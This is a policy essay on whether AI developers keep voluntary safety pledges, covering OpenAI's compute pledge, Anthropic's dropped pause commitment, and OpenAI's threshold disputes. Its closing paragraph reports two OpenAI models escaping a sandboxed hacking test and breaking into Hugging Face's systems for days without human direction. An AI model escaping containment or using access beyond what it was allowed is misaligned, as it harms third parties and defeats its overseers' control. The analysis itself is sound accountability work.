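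Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. In his description of Pachocki's plan, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This resembles an ordinary safety policy, except that developers would share the threshold, so a developer that changed its own threshold would visibly depart from the others.

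Kaplan doubted that loss would be a sufficient measure by itself. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different abilities. Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game, and that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer that treated its promise as a priced risk could stay within the limit while making its models more dangerous.

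Developers would also need to check on each other. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their computing power. Anthropic is admitting outside evaluators who will monitor such figures. If its rivals did the same, Anthropic would have much better evidence for deciding whether its promises to delay applied.

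The participants would still need a rule for responding to developers that refused to join. If the joint promise let them cross a limit whenever an outsider did, it would contain a competitor clause, and one careless company could release all of them at once.

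## How many promises have been kept

A shared limit would achieve little if developers ignored it, so their record on earlier joint promises matters. Seven developers made the first of these promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. The eight commitments were vaguely worded, so the researchers broke them into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got one point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, and the whole team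 settled the other 117 by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Half of them don't make models that produce either, so most of these got full marks automatically, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was about 17%.

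A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing about what it did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies are especially likely to stay silent about security, because details of how they guard their weights could help a thief. If 80% of the companies guarded their weights properly but only a quarter of those published evidence, the score would be 20%, close to the real one. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so they had little to guard.

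The commitment to share information allows a fairer comparison because it includes both easy and hard steps. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway, and all had joined a forum for sharing information. Only seven got the point for a forum that shares information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

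This is roughly the pattern we would expect if companies treat their promises as priced risks. But half of the companies also scored zero on an easy promise, to pay outsiders who find flaws in their systems. These "bug bounties" cost a large company little and only work if people hear about them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers a wider range of behaviour. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3. The evidence covered 37 indicators and came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

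| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

These grades are based on the experts' idea of good practice, not on what the companies promised. DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F for their safety frameworks, but only Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish one. Anthropic got the best framework grade a few months after it dropped its general pause commitment.

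In one finding directly about promises, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors. They called this moving the goalposts. The charge fits Anthropic, which removed a general duty to pause, better than Google DeepMind, which had already withdrawn its sentence about depending on what rivals did.

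Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That might explain a low grade for safeguards, but not why Mistral hadn't published the policy it promised.

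### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had to publish a safety policy by February 2025. That month the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their commitments.

METR (2025) counted twelve published policies in March and listed the same twelve in December. Twenty companies had signed by then, so eight had still not published one. These included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two of the others had published something related. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had released a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging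 Zhipu and Mistral to publish full frameworks.

xAI met the February deadline with a draft. The draft included a new deadline, three months away, for a revised version. xAI missed that one and published its final framework in August 2025. Even then, the framework described thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute later concluded that nothing in xAI's procedures connected crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing the model, so the thresholds were not really binding. xAI had kept its promise to publish a policy, eventually, with a policy that promised very little.

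### Late and missing safety reports

On March 25, 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as its most capable model yet, without publishing any safety test results. A Google executive said the company considered the release "experimental", according to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics thought Google had broken its promises to the White House and at the Seoul summit.

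Google published a six-page report on April 16, 22 days after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments and promised a longer report, which appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

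Whether the late report broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. They required Google to assess the model's risks before releasing it, and Google said it had tested the model internally. The commitments didn't set a date for publishing the results. The lawmakers asked Google to commit to a timetable in future.

Google's defence is weaker on government testing. The Seoul signatories also promised to explain how, if at all, governments take part in assessing their models. When journalists asked in April whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google didn't answer. It later told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute, but only after the launch, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

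OpenAI had a better excuse for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1, which it released that spring. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because its own o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. The White House commitments that OpenAI signed cover only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so OpenAI probably kept that promise as written. Google couldn't easily have made the same argument about a model it said led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

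### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made a much more expensive promise in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far on the problem over four years. Chips used for this research couldn't also train OpenAI's next model or serve its customers.

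In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team to which it had promised 20% of its computing power, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in April 2026 put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

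On July 31, 2024, OpenAI told a group of US senators that it would continue to uphold its pledge to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman wrote the next day, in a post quoted by NDTV, that the pledge covered "safety efforts across the entire company".

He was partly right. OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so it hadn't promised all the computing power to one team. But it had promised the computing power for controlling superhuman AI, and it described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate. If "safety efforts" now include work on current products, the promise has become much easier to keep.

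The promise was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, for example, it might have meant to use 20,000 of them on the problem for all four years, or only 5,000, which is 5% a year. It might even have meant to use 1,000 or 2,000 for the first three years and many more in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure is consistent with that last reading, which gives OpenAI until July 2027 to catch up. But a company that intended to catch up would have had little reason to break up its main team in the first year.

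### Do companies keep the cheap promises?

The individual promises can be put in a rough order of cost, starting with the cheapest.

| Promise | What keeping it takes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Explain whether governments helped test Gemini 2.5 Pro | One sentence and some embarrassment | Google answered months later |
| Publish a safety policy by February 2025 | Perhaps a few weeks of staff time | 12 of 20 companies had one by March, counting xAI's draft |
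| Publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Little, unless the launch has to wait for it | Google published it 22 days after the launch |
| Give 20% of computing power to controlling superhuman AI | Thousands of chips that could earn money elsewhere | The main team got far less, and OpenAI disbanded it |

Companies broke or bent promises at every level of cost, which doesn't fit very well with a simple version of the pricing theory, in which they keep the cheap promises and break the expensive ones. But a company can also lose very little by breaking a promise. Few of Samsung's customers chose a phone because of the Seoul commitments. If a company expects to lose nothing by ignoring a promise, it may decide that keeping it isn't worth even a few weeks of staff time.

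Google's report fits this better. Google wrote the report but didn't hold back its best model for three weeks to publish the two together, which would have been much more expensive than writing the report. Google's explanation that the release was experimental suggests that it knew the report was missing and chose to launch anyway, although the dates alone would also fit a company that was slow at writing reports.

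The 20% pledge is the most useful case because keeping it would have been expensive but not difficult. Giving a research team more chips, unlike protecting model weights, requires only a decision by the people who allocate them. OpenAI had also shown that it could keep promises by satisfying 25 of the 30 White House indicators. It kept many cheap promises but refused repeated requests under this expensive one, and a decision to treat the pledge as a priced risk explains this better than incompetence does. This is only one case, however, and the evidence comes largely from anonymous sources, some of whom may have been angry with their employer.

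Internal politics may also explain part of the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said it worsened after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Altman and lost his influence after Altman returned. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If the five are right, the team's computing power depended partly on whether someone senior could argue for it, which shouldn't be true of a binding commitment.

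### Breaches that look like disorganisation

When Anthropic updated its policy in October 2024, it reported that its first review of its own compliance had found lapses of a different kind. It had finished one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its provisional tests. In some tests, it might have got slightly better performance from the model by using standard prompting techniques. Anthropic concluded that none of these lapses had posed more than a minimal risk.

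These lapses look like mistakes by a busy organisation following new rules. Anthropic would have gained almost nothing by running tests three days late, and outsiders would probably never have found out. Weak prompting could be more serious, because it can make a model look less capable than it is and so keep it below a threshold. But Anthropic said its models were still too far from the thresholds for this to matter.

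The admission is only modest evidence of honesty, because a calculating firm might also admit to a few harmless mistakes to make the rest of its record look more believable.

Disorganisation could also explain xAI's missed deadline. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and a company without one will probably be late with a safety policy. But if xAI didn't hire a safety team because it expected no penalty for being late, its disorganisation was the result of a calculation.

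### Promises missing from the record

All of these counts over-represent promises that outsiders can check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a document, but only people inside OpenAI know how it divides its chips, and the public learned what happened to the 20% pledge because some of them talked to a journalist. Companies may have kept or broken other expensive promises without the public finding out. The individual cases are also biased towards broken promises, since journalists seldom write about a safety report that comes out on time.

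Tallies of kept promises barely cover the most important ones, which are promises to pause development or withhold a finished model. The White House commitments didn't require anyone to pause, and publishing a policy under the Seoul commitments demands much less of a developer than withholding a model. A few cases come closer, such as the dispute over whether OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. These depend on how a particular rule is interpreted, so including them in a percentage would hide most of what matters about them.

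Counts of broken promises also leave out the ones that companies rewrite. If a developer drops a pause commitment before any model triggers it, nobody can record a breach, and the company can then keep every promise in the new version. The Future of Life Institute's finding about weakened pledges is the only part of these counts that covers such changes. It doesn't show whether each company rewrote its pledge because it had learned something or because the old one was about to become burdensome.

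## Rewriting a promise before it has to be kept: Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It ran all its models under level 2 until May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3. This was the first time it had raised its protections because a model might have crossed a capability threshold. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed what level 3 covered. Nine months later, it gave up its general promise to pause if the safeguards for a future model weren't ready.

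### The first test

Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need level 3 protections. But its policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presents the switch to level 3 as a precaution that let staff refine the protections before anyone was sure they were necessary. The company had begun preparing while its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still qualified for level 2, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

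To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, AI systems that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To prevent theft, it used more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers without government backing. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

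Holden Karnofsky helped METR devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its own. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he described how staff had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products, judge customers' requests for exemptions and get outside partners to apply the same rules. He believed Anthropic would not have managed this without something like its policy. But Anthropic later described the costs as reasonable, so a company that treated its promise as a priced risk might well have done the same.

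Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the Level 3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. From May 14, it also excluded any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also expected that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

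Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the new protections but objected to Anthropic "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". Anthropic did record the change and its reasons in the policy's change log, but those reasons would have applied equally in October 2024, when the company had last clarified which attackers level 3 covered. Karnofsky later said people had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required preventing even technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. He thought Anthropic probably met the less strict reading even without the limit on outgoing data. Anthropic may only have been clarifying an ambiguous rule when it had to apply it, but it chose the reading it could meet by launch day.

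Anthropic had dropped another promise seven weeks before the launch. Its 2023 policy committed it to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. After the launch, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the company might have dropped that commitment. According to Anthropic's change log, thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, so the company would instead review the whole list of thresholds whenever it raised its safeguards. By then it had named the next thresholds, such as a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. But it left the level 4 safeguards for a future update, and they were still largely undefined when it abandoned the system of rising levels in February 2026.

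### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund compared it with the old policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which they wrote for GovAI. The main differences are these.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards not ready** | Anthropic pauses training or withholds the model | No general duty to pause |
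| **Theft of weights by foreign states** | Anthropic must protect models that could dramatically speed up AI progress | Anthropic recommends such protection for the whole industry |
| **Weapons help for people with basic training** | Level 3 safeguards | Level 3 safeguards |
| **Model that could replace an entry-level researcher** | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | Anthropic removes this threshold |
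| **Future safeguards** | Higher levels, largely undefined | A public Roadmap of goals, which Anthropic calls nonbinding |
| **Reporting** | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

On February 10, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not replace an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold for that ability. Crossing the threshold wouldn't in itself have required a pause, because the level 3 security it called for was already in place. Anthropic would also have had to write a case that the risks from misalignment were acceptable, but it had just published a report on much the same subject for Opus 4.6. The thresholds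 that could have forced a long pause were further away.

Later versions have not restored the duty to pause. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but a company can do that without any policy. It revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in May and its threshold for automated AI research in July. Anthropic has also met some of its Roadmap goals. By April it had launched research projects on unusually strong security and finished an internal report on how different data-retention rules could improve its safeguards.

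### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, and that if one company stops to build safeguards while the others continue, less careful companies take the lead and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

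The pause might also have been very long. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against thieves working for foreign states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build this in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar. When it announced the change, Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which described RAND's highest security standard as "currently not possible". That example makes the old policy look harsher than it was. Its minimum was closer to RAND's second-highest standard, although Anthropic had warned that it might need more.

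Anthropic had been more optimistic in public nine months earlier, in May 2025, when version 2.2 of the policy described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for three months by then. One adviser's opinion isn't the company's, but outsiders reading the policy could not have known that the person working full-time on it wanted to remove its central promise.

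A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a company's actions are what make it careful, so it can't give up being careful in order to keep a careful company in the lead. Anthropic could reply that it does useful things at the front of the race that a rival might not do. For instance, some other developers have adopted classifiers similar to its own. But this reply justifies staying in front only as long as Anthropic keeps doing such things when they are expensive.

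Williams and Freund worried about losing the signal that a pause would send. A company that gives up sales because it thinks its model is dangerous is hard to ignore, and governments might respond by acting against the whole industry. Williams and Freund didn't expect the same reaction to a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway.

Karnofsky thought a lone pause would probably backfire. If Anthropic stopped on evidence as ambiguous as its biology tests, he expected people to find it "deluded and over-alarmist" and rivals to raise money and hire more easily. He also thought a company has more credibility when it proposes that everyone stop if it looks likely to win. He didn't rule out a lone pause in future, but doubted that anyone could specify the right circumstances in advance. Since no leading developer had tried a long pause,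 neither side had much evidence for its prediction.

If only collective action can work, Anthropic has a strong reason to campaign for it. Williams and Freund thought its efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what its own argument implied, though they recognised that the political climate was difficult. Karnofsky agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies", but one critic on LessWrong complained that he had said so in a single sentence deep inside a very long post. Someone else replied that the new policy was a way of preparing for regulation, since under it Anthropic publishes the risks, sets out what the whole industry should do and gives outside reviewers some practice.

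### Pressure to deny a threshold

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid certain conclusions about its own models. If staff decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop work for a long time. The evidence was often ambiguous, so reasonable people could defend either answer. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but said he wanted to be able to describe the risk without worrying about what the description would trigger.

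This is a good argument about how to design a policy, and it is also evidence about the company. A firm that treated its pause commitment as a hard limit would not count the cost of pausing as a reason to decide that a model was safe. Karnofsky's account shows that people deciding about thresholds were well aware of that cost. They may not have given in to the commercial pressure, but the company evidently hadn't shielded them from it.

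Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by keeping the consequence and letting someone else make the judgment. Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 requires independent review only in narrow circumstances, which leaves Anthropic "grading its own homework". Karnofsky replied that suitable reviewers were scarce. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to do the work. If a reviewer was unfair, the company would also struggle to defend itself without revealing secrets. METR's detailed reviews later in 2026 suggest that Anthropic could overcome at least some of these difficulties.

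Weakening the promise reduced the incentive but did not remove it, because deciding that a model can automate AI research could still trigger one of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay.

### An honest, weaker promise

From these premises, Anthropic concluded that it should promise only what it could do alone. Williams and Freund considered two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, or kept the commitment and used its competitor clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to prefer it to either alternative because Anthropic had explained itself openly and added the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

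Karnofsky also expected the Roadmap to motivate staff better than the old requirements. He said he would run five kilometres faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record. Blocking jailbreaks had been ambitious, but engineers could see how to do it. Security that could withstand state attackers was so far off that Anthropic could only try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that it wouldn't need the full standard soon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), worried that staff would have less reason to invest in precautions once missing a target could no longer stop a launch.

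The argument for honesty doesn't explain why the new promises are so modest. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its Roadmap goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic could have made either promise without letting a careless rival take the lead.

They also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open. Karnofsky thought there was little to lose, since he didn't believe such a policy would make any frontier developer pause or slow down significantly on its own. He preferred that developers admit this. He was speaking for himself, not Anthropic, but he had helped invent these policies. If he is right, every developer's pause commitment is a priced risk, at least when keeping it would mean a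 long delay.

He wanted a safety policy to achieve the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He didn't value business goals for their own sake, but feared that very expensive rules would create a backlash against safety work and lead staff to follow the letter of the rules while ignoring their purpose. This may be a sensible way to choose rules, but it also prices them, by weighing the risk each one reduces against the harm it does to the business.

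### What people had been told

Anthropic's critics and defenders agree on more than the angry reaction suggests. Mowshowitz wrote that practically nobody wanted Anthropic to pause when pausing made no sense, just because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both still wanted the company held responsible for breaking a promise. Critics and defenders now disagree largely about whether Anthropic had made a promise at all.

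A careful reader could have known that Anthropic's promise was conditional, because the policy always allowed Anthropic to change it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which introduced the idea of such policies, also warned that voluntary commitments wouldn't contain the risks by themselves, and suggested that developers leave themselves an exception in case others rushed ahead. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy included such an exception, though in a footnote.

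Employees often described it more firmly. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Habryka recalled staff telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the weights from state-backed hackers. That protection is one of the requirements that version 3.0 turned into a recommendation.

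Hubinger answered in the LessWrong discussion that he had said only that the policy made its conditions clear, not that Anthropic couldn't change them. Habryka replied that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Hubinger's distinction is correct, but few people who hear that a company "commits to pausing" would think of it. Karnofsky conceded that the old policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

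How much people relied on that impression is harder to establish. One former believer wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought this was probably partly true, but was surprised to see so few specific examples. Habryka's account relies on his memory of private conversations, and he said that Karnofsky himself had always been more cautious. Other readers had never expected Anthropic to stop. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, posted at the time of the launch, thought the company was unlikely to pause and wait for its safety measures to be good enough.

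Habryka argued that the firmer impression benefited Anthropic by making it more acceptable for people worried about AI to work there and by holding off criticism. If so, this was a case of Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency, because the company changed the terms after it had received the benefits.

### Which kind of firm?

The way Anthropic made the change is fairly consistent with how a principled firm would act. It announced the change before any model had forced it to pause, kept its existing safeguards and argued its case in public. Karnofsky had been objecting since February 2025, and METR's suggested exception shows that the objection to pausing alone is as old as the policies themselves, so Anthropic didn't invent it when it became useful.

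The direction of the changes better fits a calculating firm. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in 2024, dropped the promise to define level 4 and narrowed the security standard in 2025, and removed the duty to pause in 2026. Over those years its models grew more capable and the old requirements came closer to taking effect. Anthropic also added duties to report and to admit reviewers, but these burdened it relatively little, whereas the rules it loosened could have stopped its work. A week before version 3.0, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported Amodei's admission that the company struggled to balance safety with profits.

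Incompetence also helps explain why Anthropic needed a new policy. It had promised security that it didn't know how to build, and its staff disagreed about what even the nearer standard meant. Karnofsky had assumed in 2023 that companies would object to requirements they couldn't meet. But incompetence doesn't explain why Anthropic chose to drop the pause altogether.

If pausing had no downside, Anthropic would still have had good reasons to rewrite much of the policy, including the undefined levels and the confused security standard. But it would have had no reason to remove the duty to pause, because pausing wouldn't have given anyone else the lead or put pressure on the people judging the risk. By that test, Anthropic treated the commitment as a priced risk. The risk included both lost sales and, Anthropic believed, harm to the public if careless companies led the industry. But Anthropic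 could have foreseen this in 2023, when it promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. It may not have foreseen a pause lasting years, but that would have justified keeping the duty and limiting the length of a pause, to six months for example.

None of this proves that Anthropic's leaders were insincere. Suppose an outsider initially thought the company was equally likely to be principled or calculating, and expected 40% of principled firms and 60% of calculating ones to make this rewrite. The chance that Anthropic is principled would then fall from 50% to 40%, a fairly small change for such a controversial decision.

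Documents from before the rewrite could move that estimate much further. The most useful would show when Anthropic expected its next models to cross a threshold, how long it thought the resulting pause would last, and whether anyone proposed a limited pause or compared lost revenue with the likely criticism. They might also settle why the change came when it did. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, said Anthropic had misjudged the political environment of 2026, while Karnofsky called the lack of regulation old news and attributed the change mainly to flaws in the original design.

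Anthropic's later behaviour will be informative too. If it objects only to pausing alone in a close race, it should support a law that makes every developer pause, and it should be willing to wait when it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz expects it to use its rivals as an excuse to continue almost regardless of the risk, but has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever takes a long pause despite significant harm to its own interests. The training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is an obvious candidate, although it may last only six weeks.

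## Crossing a stated threshold: OpenAI and the Astra model

No model had triggered Anthropic's general duty to pause when the company dropped it. OpenAI kept a similar rule, and in August 2026 it announced that a new model, Astra, might have crossed the rule's threshold. It paused only some of its work on Astra and released the model 27 days later.

### What the framework required

The April 2025 framework applies its High and Critical thresholds to a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect its weights from theft, guard against misuse before release, and guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

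A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI made two different commitments about a Critical model. In the table of thresholds, it promised to halt further development until it had "specified" safeguards and security standards that would be good enough. In the main text, it promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

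The first promise is weaker than it sounds because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the standard. Suppose OpenAI's engineers decide that every computer running a Critical model must be encrypted, monitored and cut off from the internet. They could write this down in a day and then need six weeks to put it in place. The halt would end after the first day. The second promise would still apply during the six weeks, but it doesn't explicitly require a halt, so OpenAI would have to judge how much work could safely continue.

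The 2023 trial version was stricter on this point. OpenAI decided whether to continue developing a model based on its risk score after safeguards, so the safeguards had to exist and work.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It didn't promise to, but an update would have been the obvious place to set the missing standard.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

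The first argument about these clauses concerned the High threshold. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed all three tests the company used as warning signs.

Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of launching the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the safety report released with the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to make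 its intended meaning explicit in future versions.

OpenAI based its reading on the words "in conjunction with", which appear in the framework next to long-range autonomy, in the column that describes the danger. The column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. A separate table, on abilities that OpenAI was still learning to measure, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category. Because that instruction is in the row for long-range autonomy, it could apply to every High model or only to those that are also autonomous. OpenAI's reading is therefore possible, but not the most natural one. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

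Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The evidence was mixed. The model solved none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company. But US government testers found that it was still making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours, and OpenAI mentioned "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its own summary of one set of tests.

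OpenAI also applied two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High because it couldn't rule High out, but as lacking autonomy because nobody had shown that the model was autonomous. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

OpenAI could have complied without delaying the public launch, because the disputed safeguards covered internal use. It could have limited its staff's use of the model until its monitoring improved. The existing system reviewed their use of the coding tool after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that this couldn't prevent harm in the way a formal safeguards report would require. But keeping engineers from using the company's best coding model would have slowed their work just as OpenAI was trying to regain its lead in AI coding.

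This looks like a priced risk, because OpenAI announced a convenient interpretation on the day it needed one. It could also be incompetence, since OpenAI said it had only recently noticed the problem, and someone who wanted to leave a loophole would probably have drafted it more neatly. The Midas Project replied that a company that finds an unclear rule should clarify it before the release. That would have been easy, and OpenAI would have had to defend the change before benefiting from it.

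### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. They reportedly acted for days without human direction.

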